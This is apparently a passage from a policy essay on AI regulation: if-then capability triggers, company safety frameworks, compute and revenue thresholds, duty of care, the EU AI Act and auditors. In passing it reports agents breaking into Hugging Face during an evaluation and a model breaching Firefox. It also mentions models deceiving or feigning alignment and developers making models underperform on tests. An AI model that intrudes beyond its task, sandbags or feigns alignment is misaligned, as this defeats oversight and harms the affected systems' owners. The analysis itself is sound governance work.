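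With several developers, the most optimistic one may determine how far the frontier advances. If three companies had beliefs of 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95, their ideal levels would be 1.73, 2.20 and 2.94, and without a limit the frontier would reach 2.94 even though their average belief was 0.90. Koh and Sanguanmoo treat a race as if it were a single developer with a greater appetite for risk. Their limit still works in a race as long as it binds every company. A separate risk ceiling for each company is less reliable, because total risk rises as companies enter. In Gan's scenario, three companies are each allowed a hazard of about 1.6% a month, or 4.9% in total, and a fourth company would raise the total to about 6.6%.

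The models also assume a single regulator that wants what is best for society. If companies can choose between regulators, they may be bound only by the most lenient limit. A regulator that raises the limit under political pressure, without new evidence, loses the guarantee. The theorem shows that a regulator with the public's interests has no reason to abandon an adaptive quota, but it does not cover a regulator with different interests.

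The possibility of a foreign rival weakens the case for a quota the most. If a country stops at 1.10 and a rival continues to 2.20, the first country may suffer the harm anyway and lose some of the benefits. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave international coordination to future work. Gan's model represents the rival only through the deadline, but its results still depend heavily on the lead. Safety research has to be at least 57% as productive as estimated with a 12-month allowance, about 72% with six months, and about 95% with none.

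Competition between countries affects the arguments about adoption less. A country that keeps AI out of its schools for a few years can avoid much of the harm to its own pupils, whatever other countries do. It can also learn from their experience, which weakens Gans's case for adopting early, because only some countries need to use the technology first for the rest to learn from it.

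## Rules triggered by capability, computing power or company size

A trigger rule sets in advance what must happen once a model or a company meets a stated condition. Unlike a hard quota, it lets development continue. People who disagree about when a danger will arrive can therefore support the same rule. A legislator who expects AI to help amateurs make weapons next year and one who expects it never will can both vote for a trigger, since it imposes little burden if the danger never comes.

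Holden Karnofsky made a similar argument in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). An if-then commitment is a developer's promise to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delay the model if those safeguards are missing. Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea in 2023, worked through one example in detail.

### From a named danger to a duty

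The danger in the example is a model that can stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people know how to make such weapons, and very few of those want to. A model that could coach a beginner would greatly increase the number of people who are both able and willing to make them.

A capability threshold has to be precise. Karnofsky imagined a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, but no deep expertise. A model crosses the threshold if its advice would give this person a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of making and releasing a weapon that causes a catastrophe.

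Nobody can directly test whether a model can coach someone through making a weapon, because the experiment would involve making the weapon. Researchers can ask volunteers to attempt the hardest stages in a laboratory with a harmless substitute, some with the model's help and some without, but this is slow and expensive. They can also have a human expert play the AI in a chat window, see where beginners get stuck, and turn those points into quick automated tests. Most tests in 2024 were just questions about biology or chemistry. A model that can't answer them probably can't coach a weapon-maker, but one that can may still be a poor coach.

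Such tests were useful while models failed them. Once a model passes, its developer has to either run the expensive experiments or treat the model as if it has crossed the threshold. Anthropic did the latter in May 2025, when it could no longer rule out that its newest model had reached the company's threshold for weapons assistance.

Testers may also miss abilities that appear with better prompts or tools. Karnofsky therefore recommended a buffer, so that the duty begins when a model seems close to the threshold. Anthropic's first policy set the buffer at a factor of six in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in method. Suppose effective compute grows ninefold a year, a rate Anthropic's current policy uses as an illustration. It would then triple in six months, so a company that tests every six months would catch a model inside the buffer. If progress were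 twice as fast, effective compute would grow ninefold in six months, and a model could pass through the whole buffer between two tests. Anthropic's 2024 policy also called for new tests whenever effective compute had quadrupled. Under that rule, tests become more frequent as progress speeds up, about every four months at the faster pace, without anyone having to forecast the change.

The safeguard in Karnofsky's example has two parts. The model must reliably withhold the advice, even from a determined user, and terrorists must be highly unlikely to obtain the model's weights, since anyone who has them can undo the training that makes the model refuse. Testers check the first part by trying to extract the advice, and the safeguard passes only if they fail. A developer that can't provide both protections shouldn't deploy the model or even store it.

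Someone also has to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. In 2024 the company made these decisions itself, possibly with its board, and planned to commission outside audits. Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to hold back companies racing towards large commercial opportunities. He thought if-then commitments might be mature enough to write into regulation in about two years, or around autumn 2026.

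### How the companies have rewritten their triggers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks of this kind by mid-2024, and all three have since changed them substantially.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from an AI governance research group, notes that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Some of the first revisions concerned feasibility. After finishing one round of tests three days past its three-month deadline, Anthropic extended the interval to six months, explaining that rushing made the tests worse. Other revisions changed what a trigger required. A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own was originally meant to trigger stronger safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic made it a checkpoint for further testing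 instead, because it no longer believed that the ability, at the level first chosen, called for stronger safeguards.

The largest change came in February 2026. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace. It now commits to delaying a highly capable model in two situations. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs. It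 may pause in other circumstances, but it hasn't promised to.

OpenAI's framework originally had four levels of risk. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* announces that the company has reduced these to two thresholds, High and Critical, and will handle persuasion through other policies. Under the revised *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI can't release a model that reaches High until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

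Google DeepMind at first set thresholds but chose the safeguards case by case. It later recommended security levels for them, and in September 2025 it added a threshold for harmful manipulation. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its framework five months earlier. The two companies had much the same published evidence but moved in opposite directions on a similar danger, which suggests that the choice of triggers depends heavily on judgment.

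### Astra crosses a threshold

OpenAI's framework had its clearest test on August 7, 2026, when the company said it couldn't rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had Critical abilities in cyberattack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements and said it would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were ready. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes plans to secure the company's research systems and extend its monitoring of models' written reasoning. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the extra computing power needed for the monitoring at about 20%.

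On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the threshold. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it two days later with stronger protections (*Safety overview*, 2026).

The trigger worked in that it led OpenAI to slow down, spend money and add safeguards it might otherwise have left for later, without having forecast when such a model would arrive. But only 27 days passed between the first warning and the release, and OpenAI judged both that Astra had crossed the threshold and that the new protections were sufficient, while it was also rewriting the framework. And in July, before OpenAI had placed any model at the Critical level, its agents had already broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during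 a security evaluation.

### Anthropic meets a threshold by expecting to

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how hard it can be to tell whether a condition has been met. A company meets the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if its AI is improving at twice the normal rate, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research. Twice the normal rate means two years' worth of progress in one year, not a doubling of researchers' productivity. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a steady pace wouldn't count, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI's help. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

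In August Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR had access to the private version of that report and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that they hadn't.

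Anthropic announced on November 10, in an amendment to its share prospectus, that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the wording changed over three filings in about two weeks. In the first, Anthropic warned that it might not notice an acceleration until afterwards. In the second, it added that this had already happened once. In the third, it said it had met the threshold based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

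So a forecast triggered a rule that was meant to make forecasts unnecessary. Acting on a forecast is probably better than waiting, since by the time test scores show faster progress, the research behind them is already finished. But it makes the rule harder for outsiders to check, and Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Zinner points out that Anthropic didn't say which models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when.

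The threshold doesn't require a pause, but at that point Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats, including threats from the AI systems themselves. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic alignment tests, and risk reports reviewed by at least one outside expert.

At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a law setting speed limits on AI that improves AI, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), and the company adopted a small version of one. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use that model for research on making later models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, notes that the proposed law would require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing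 to pace the frontier*, finds the offer hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models would bring AI to a decisive level. The voluntary wait would then add at most 84 days in total, and the legal one 12 to 18 months. Häggström objects to the length of the wait, but the trigger is well designed because the condition is simple and nobody has to guess when it will be met.

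### Whether a trigger binds the company that wrote it

A company can always escape a trigger that it is allowed to rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about Anthropic's February rewrite, Karnofsky, who now works there, says the company always had this power and had warned that it might drop key commitments if rivals weren't making similar ones. He concedes that people could easily have taken the earlier versions for something more binding. His 2024 essay had suggested "escape clauses" for voluntary commitments in case a less careful developer was about to take the lead.

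A company can revise a threshold because it has learned more or because the threshold has become inconvenient, and the revision can look the same either way. Anthropic's 2024 decision about self-copying models may have been correct. People often choose a threshold when the capability seems remote and alarming. By the time it arrives, they understand it better, but they also have more money at stake. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes holding developers to the triggers that people would plausibly have written in 2020, such as an AI that deceives or only pretends to be aligned. Models have since done or nearly done these things, so on this view the companies should pause. Nobody can know what people would have written, and some of the imagined triggers may have been bad. Still, the exercise is a useful check on the tendency to find each threshold less worrying once a model has crossed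 it.

Triggers that companies write for themselves do have some force. They give safety staff a deadline and a reason to ask for funding, and a company that drops one has to explain itself to employees, customers and the press. They are weakest when keeping the commitment would hurt the company most, because the company then has the strongest reason to rewrite it.

California's SB 53 requires the largest frontier developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A company may change its framework, and even remove a trigger, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic addresses the statute in separate compliance documents, so its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

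In *A Moving Target*, Leicht doubts that legislators should write if-then rules yet. If an expert panel decides whether the condition holds, companies can't tell when the law will apply to them. If a specific test decides it, developers can train their models to do well on it or, worse, to do badly so that they stay outside the law. Leicht adds that politicians get little credit for a law that does nothing on the day it passes. Astra and the November filing support the first worry, since even the companies were unsure where their models stood. SB 53 partly avoids the political problem because it imposes duties now and leaves the capability triggers to the companies' frameworks.

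### Counting operations

Legislators who want a condition they can write into law have usually chosen a set amount of training compute. This is a proxy threshold, which uses a measurable quantity in place of the danger itself.

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must then assess and reduce serious risks, among other duties. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model below that threshold on other grounds, including its number of users.

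American orders and bills have generally used a threshold ten times as high. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that exceeded the same threshold and cost over $100 million to train. SB 53 also uses 10^26 and counts the operations used to refine the model later.

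Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of its training data can estimate its training compute, the total number of operations used to train it. Developers measure size in parameters, which are the model's adjustable numbers, and data in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × tokens.

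Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024, with 405 billion parameters on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Meta's training run used almost four times the computing power of the European threshold and well under half that of the American one. With the same number of parameters, it would have crossed the European threshold after about 4 trillion tokens and the American one after about 41 trillion. A company chooses the numbers of parameters and training tokens before it starts, so it usually knows in advance which laws will apply, which it could not learn from any capability test.

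For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should count only those parameters. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about a third of the European threshold. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model above the threshold.

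### Why compute thresholds wear out

DeepSeek-V3 also shows how quickly training compute can become a poor proxy for danger. It came out five months after Llama 3.1 and used less than a tenth of the training compute, yet it did better on most measures in its developer's own tests. A regulator relying on the European presumption would have examined Llama 3.1 but not the stronger DeepSeek-V3.

Better training methods cause this sort of drift all the time. If they make training three times as efficient every year, as in Anthropic's illustration, a capability that once took 10^26 operations takes 10^25 about two years later. At that rate, a model trained today with 10^25 operations would match one that needed 2.7 × 10^26 in December 2023, when European negotiators agreed on their threshold. Companies have also been spending more on training, so more models exceed the threshold every year. A fixed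 threshold may therefore cover many ordinary models while missing efficient ones that are more capable than any the drafters had in mind.

Companies have also moved computation from training to use. A model performs about two operations per parameter to write each token, so a 1,000-token answer from a model the size of Llama 3.1 takes about 8 × 10^14 operations. If the model first works through 100,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses roughly a hundred times as much computation and may solve much harder problems, but its training compute stays the same. Leicht uses this shift to explain why the AI Act needed further adjustment soon after its drafters had added rules for general-purpose models, and why it would have been hard to identify the frontier under SB 1047 within a year.

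In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one. Training a 30-billion-parameter model this way on 2 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10^23 operations, about a twenty-eighth of the European threshold of 10^25, yet the small model may acquire a good part of the large one's ability. New York's legislature tried to close this gap in 2025 by passing a version of the RAISE Act that covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. A developer could also stay below the European threshold by training ten specialised models to work together, each with 9 × 10^24 operations, even though the total would be nine times the threshold.

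OpenAI has suggested a measure closer to capability than training compute is. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes its call for a series of thresholds. At each one, all leading developers would have to show adequate safeguards before going further. One measure would be perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Better methods can improve perplexity even when training compute stays the same. But perplexity wouldn't capture the ability a model gains by reasoning for longer, and OpenAI proposes to use it alongside other tests. The company hasn't said where the first threshold should be or what evidence would satisfy it.

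### Regulating the company instead of the model

California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 operations and that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, originally set a threshold of $100 million in spending on computing power. Amendments replaced this with California's $500 million revenue test. In both states, these tests determine which developers must publish a safety framework and which are subject to full reporting duties.

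A company is easier to regulate than a model in some ways. Auditors check its accounts, and it still exists after it has replaced its models. Splitting one large model into several small ones doesn't change the company's revenue. Rules based on company size also spare universities and small firms the cost of compliance.

A better argument is that some dangers don't come from any single model. Anthropic judged that it had met its threshold for automated research based on the pace of the whole company, and it didn't think its newest released model had met the threshold. A rule that applied only to released models would not have covered this. Nor would it cover security failures during testing, which can do damage before a product exists.

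The main objection to the revenue test is that a company with few sales could train a very powerful model and still escape the heaviest duties. Safe Superintelligence, an American start-up, had no product to sell when investors valued it at $32 billion in April 2025. Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, reported revenue of about $43 million for 2024, and even ten times that would be below the threshold. One of its later models, GLM 5.3, broke into recent versions of Firefox without human help. New York's original spending test would have been better at covering a rich laboratory with no customers, although Californian and New York law has limited reach over a developer in China under either test.

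Counting the previous year's revenue also creates a delay. If a company's sales rise from $400 million in 2026 to $900 million in 2027, it doesn't become "large" until 2028. And as capabilities get cheaper to develop, more of the dangerous models will come from developers too small for a revenue test to cover.

| Trigger | How easy it is to measure | How a developer could avoid it | How close it is to the danger |
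|---|---|---|---|
| Capability test | Hard, because good tests are slow and results depend on prompts and tools | Train for the test, make the model underperform, or interpret the results generously | Closest |
| Training compute | Easy for the developer, often before training starts, but outsiders may have to estimate it | Use more efficient methods, distillation, several smaller models or more computation in use | Fairly close at first, then further away as methods improve |
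| Company revenue | Easy, from audited accounts | Develop models for a long time before selling anything | Furthest, since it mainly shows who can afford the duties |

The triggers work better together because their weaknesses differ. Regulators can use revenue and compute, which cost little to check, to decide which companies must run expensive tests, then use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs. SB 53 already has roughly this structure. Its weakness is that the legislature set the conditions for revenue and compute but left companies to write the one for capability, which is most closely tied to the danger, and to judge when they have met it.

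## Broad duties, and who keeps the detail up to date

A legislature that can't write a good test for dangerous capabilities can impose a broad duty instead, such as reasonable care. Broad wording lasts longer than a list of techniques because it names little that can go out of date. But companies are then less certain what they have to do, and the important decisions about what the duty requires of each new model pass to whoever interprets it, who may be a judge, an official or a private auditor.

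### Results, methods and technologies

An outcome-based rule states the result to be achieved and leaves the technique open. A technology-neutral rule applies whatever technology people use. A rule can be one without being the other, as these invented rules about medical records show:

| | Applies only to chatbots | Applies to any technology |
|---|---|---|
| States a result | A chatbot must not reveal a patient's records to strangers | Nobody may reveal a patient's records to strangers |
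| Prescribes a method | A chatbot company must delete medical conversations after 30 days | Anyone who keeps medical records must log who opens them |

The top-left rule lets engineers choose the technique, but it wouldn't cover an AI agent that handles records without chatting to anyone. The logging rule covers every technology but might become useless if software started opening millions of records a day.

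Both kinds of rule can be precise. The American exhaust limits of 1970 set a required result in grams per mile, so a carmaker could measure whether it had complied. A duty of "reasonable care" sets no such number. Its vagueness helps it stay applicable as technology changes, but also makes it harder to know what counts as compliance.

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow compared precise rules with broad standards by looking at when people work out what the law requires. Legislators do most of that work in advance when they write a precise rule, while companies, lawyers and courts do it case by case under a broad standard. Suppose a precise rule costs $10 million to write and $1,000 to apply to each case, while a broad standard costs $1 million to write and $20,000 to apply. The rule becomes cheaper after about 474 cases. If it stays useful for ten years, 48 cases a year are enough to justify it,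 but if new AI models make it obsolete after one year, there must be 474 cases in that year. Rapid change therefore favours broad standards, except for situations that come up very often.

### Reasonable care for a chatbot and for an agent

Negligence law requires a company to take the care that a reasonable company would take in its position. American courts sometimes apply Judge Learned Hand's formula, under which a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent.

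Hand had earlier shown how this duty can keep up with technology. In 1928 two tugboats lost the coal barges they were towing in a storm off the American east coast. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed the weather warnings. No statute required radios, and most tug companies didn't supply them. But in 1932 Hand's court held the tugs' owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. Nobody had needed to foresee radio when the duty of care developed. The owners, however, didn't find out what the law required until four years after the storm.

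For a chatbot, the duty is fairly easy to apply. Suppose a company expects two serious injuries a year among users who discuss self-harm with its chatbot, each causing a $5 million loss. A better system for recognising those conversations would cost $3 million a year and prevent half the injuries, saving $5 million, so leaving it out would be careless. The company can estimate these figures because it has millions of conversations to sample, and a court can look at what its competitors do.

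An autonomous agent makes the same calculation much harder. Suppose monitoring the agent costs $3 million a year and would prevent an accident costing $200 million, such as a break-in at another company. Reasonable care requires the monitoring if the chance of that accident is above 1.5% a year, but there is no long record of similar accidents to show whether the chance is 1% or 3%. Responsibility is also harder to assign, because the developer trained the model, a second company gave it access to its systems, and a user told it what to do.

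Long tasks also change what counts as careful behaviour. If each step an agent takes has an independent 0.1% chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe step in a thousand-step task is about 63%. Checking each answer might be enough for a chatbot, but an agent would instead need limits on its permissions, records of its actions and a reliable way to stop it. The phrase "reasonable care" covers both systems without amendment, but almost everything a developer has to do in practice is different.

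Legislators can reduce this uncertainty by explaining a broad duty without prescribing a technique. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), which amended the AI Act, is a good example. Since December 2 it has banned AI systems intended to make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It also bans systems that foreseeably and reproducibly make such material if they lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. According to the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, including when users try foreseeable ways around them. The preamble lists examples such as filters and training a model to refuse, but doesn't require any particular one. A safeguard that is adequate now may therefore be inadequate in 2028, even if the regulation's wording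 hasn't changed.

American proposals rely on similar duties. Reason (2025) described the AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill that would have given AI companies a duty of care. In October 2026, a House Democrat published a draft to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, Kornbluh (2026) suggests that courts could treat a breach of specific safety rules as evidence of negligence. A developer would then know, before any accident, some of what reasonable care requires, and the general duty would still cover dangers the rules had missed.

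### Europe writes its law early

The AI Act is the largest attempt so far to write binding law while the technology is still changing. Most other regulators began with ethics guidelines and recommendations, as Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*.

The European Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act set rules according to how AI is used. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and classed others as "high-risk", including AI for hiring, credit decisions, education and policing. Suppliers of high-risk systems would have to manage risks, keep records and provide for human oversight. The draft defined AI by a list of techniques, which the Commission could amend.

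Rules about uses suit a program built to screen job applications, because its maker knows what it is for, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose. Under the first draft of the EU's AI Act, most of the duties would have fallen on whichever company adapted the model for screening, and that company usually couldn't retrain the model or inspect its training data. National governments began adding provisions on general-purpose AI during the negotiations, some of them before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The European Parliament proposed its own version in June 2023. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy still wanted to leave the underlying models to codes of conduct. Negotiators agreed on the chapter covering general-purpose models that December, 32 months after the first draft.

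The chapter combines broad duties with details that are easier to change than a statute. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must assess and reduce that risk, by whatever technique works. The Commission can raise or lower the training-compute threshold for this category through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law. Parliament or the national governments can block such an act within three months, or six if either asks for longer. The Commission's power lasts five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless either objects.

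A code of practice supplies more of the detail. Independent experts drafted it in about nine months, with comments from companies and others. The Commission published it in July 2025, three weeks before the duties on general-purpose models began. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary. Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety chapter, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The 2026 regulation describes such codes as having "limited legal effect", since following one doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance.

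The high-risk rules also depended on work by standards bodies and national governments, and much of it was late. In 2023 the Commission asked European standards bodies to translate the Act's general requirements into technical ones by April 2025, but they missed the date. Only eight of the 27 member states had named a contact point for enforcement by March 2026, seven months after their deadline, according to a briefing from the European Parliament's research service cited by the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026).

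The European Commission proposed postponing the duties in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), dated November 19. The resulting regulation came into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the original start date for most high-risk systems. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes it as the first formal set of amendments to the Act. The official explanation for the revision was the missing standards and authorities, and the record supports at least that part, though some commentators had attributed the revision to American pressure.

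The Act stood as follows on December 5, 2026:

| Part of the Act | Position |
|---|---|
| Original bans, such as social scoring | In application since February 2025 |
| New ban on systems that make non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material | In application since December 2, 2026 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | In application since August 2025, but models already on the market then have until August 2027 |
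| Commission's power to enforce those duties | In application since August 2, 2026 |
| Duty to disclose and mark AI-generated content | In application since August 2, 2026, with an extension to December 2 for marking by systems already on sale |
| Duties on high-risk systems listed by use | Postponed 16 months, to December 2, 2027 |
| Duties on high-risk AI in regulated products | Postponed a year, to August 2, 2028 |

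The Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). But the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

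The Act provides some evidence against legislating early. Its drafters organised it around uses just before general-purpose models became the main concern. The first high-risk duties will apply more than six and a half years after the draft, and legislators acknowledged in the amending regulation that compliance was a heavier burden than expected. Vague wording also caused problems. The Act's definition of a "safety component" was so unclear that companies couldn't tell whether their products were high-risk, so legislators specified that features serving only convenience or efficiency don't count. They also weakened a duty to ensure that staff had a "sufficient level" of AI literacy, so companies now have to support their staff's learning but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

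Timing was not the only cause of the delay, though. The postponed duties also depended on technical standards and 27 national administrations. The general-purpose AI chapter, which negotiators wrote last and in a hurry, took effect on schedule, with one central office to enforce it and a code ready just in time. Having a law to amend also saved time. The revision took about eight months from proposal to entry into force, compared with 39 for the original. It is too early to tell whether enforcement will make models safer, but Europe could demand information from developers in August 2026 without passing new legislation.

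### Choosing who updates the detail

Legislators can give the job of updating a rule to several kinds of body, or keep the job themselves by making a law expire or ordering a review.

| Method | Speed | Legitimacy | Risk of capture by industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert agency | Months to years | Strong if a statute gives it clear powers | Moderate, since many of its experts come from the industry |
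| Technical standards | Usually years | Rests on technical agreement, with little public say | High, since companies supply many of the people who write them |
| Licensed private auditors | Can change their tests between audits | Depends on the licence and on who chooses the auditor | High if the company chooses and pays |
| Industry body under public supervision | Possibly every three months | Comes mainly from the supervising agency | High if companies control the money or the board |
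| Soft law | Weeks to about a year | Depends on who took part | High if companies write it and nobody checks |
| Sunset or review clause | Dates fixed in the statute | Strong, since elected legislators decide | Concentrated at each renewal |

AI can change a lot in the time between a fast update and a slow one. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about 1.8-fold between quarterly updates, tenfold between yearly ones and 100-fold in two years. A test of what models can do could need replacing at each update, while a duty to keep a model's weights secure might need only occasional changes.

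The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would combine an agency with private auditors. Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced it on July 23 (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). In August, after the break-in at Hugging Face, one of them, Suhas Subramanyam, pressed for a committee to take up the bill in September and add language on containing AI systems (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action after the bill's referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced.

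Under the bill, a new under secretary in the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks and would then review them at least once a year. This official could also raise, but not lower, the thresholds that decide which models and companies the law covers, including a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. That is a serious flaw, because dangerous capabilities need less training compute as methods improve. The official could exempt models that had become ordinary but couldn't extend the law to dangerous ones trained with less compute. The European Commission can move its threshold in either direction.

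Senator Mark Kelly's framework, as Kornbluh describes it, would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies six months to publish hazard levels for AI and the safeguards that each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and would resemble the biosafety levels that laboratories handling dangerous microbes already follow. The deadline won't achieve much if the agencies don't have people who can do the work. Kornbluh wants a new expert agency with its own source of funding. She contrasts the roughly $10 million a year that the government's AI testing centre receives with the $2.1 billion that the Food and Drug Administration spends on overseeing drugs.

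### Auditors, and who picks them

Illinois has gone furthest among the states in using private auditors. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require such audits. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that California, under SB 813, will soon start designating and overseeing independent organisations that verify AI risks. An early version of that bill would also have given developers certified by these organisations a defence against some injury lawsuits.

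The FRONTIER Act would require a yearly audit of any frontier developer that, over three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also need an assessment by a licensed verifier. To get a licence, a verifier would have to explain how its methods will keep up with changes in AI. It would lose the licence if technology made those methods obsolete. It could also lose it if a model it had approved turned out to be too dangerous, unless it had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Congress wouldn't have to know which tests will work in 2029, because verifiers would have to keep their methods up to date to stay licensed.

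A verifier that depends on fees from developers also has a reason to be lenient. The FRONTIER Act includes conflict-of-interest rules to limit this, and *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that the Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether auditors remain independent of the industry. According to Kornbluh, a House bill from Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy would go further by having the government assign the testers.

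There is good evidence for assigning auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and other economists ran an experiment with auditors who measured factory pollution. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had some readings checked. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had complied, and the factories cut their pollution.

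The Gujarat checks worked because a second inspector could go back to the same chimney and measure it again. AI auditors have few measurements that reliable. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a proposed federal framework relied on evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and certified assessors that don't yet exist, and expects these to take several years to build. If that is right, an agency could write licensing rules in 180 days and still have hardly any qualified auditors to license.

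### A FINRA for AI

On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would be modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The body would use its own benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models. Developers would at first share these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, for tests of dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattack and biology. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body would update the tests "perhaps quarterly to start", discard those that had become too easy, and eventually write secret tests of its own so that developers couldn't train for them. It could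 also coordinate a slowdown.

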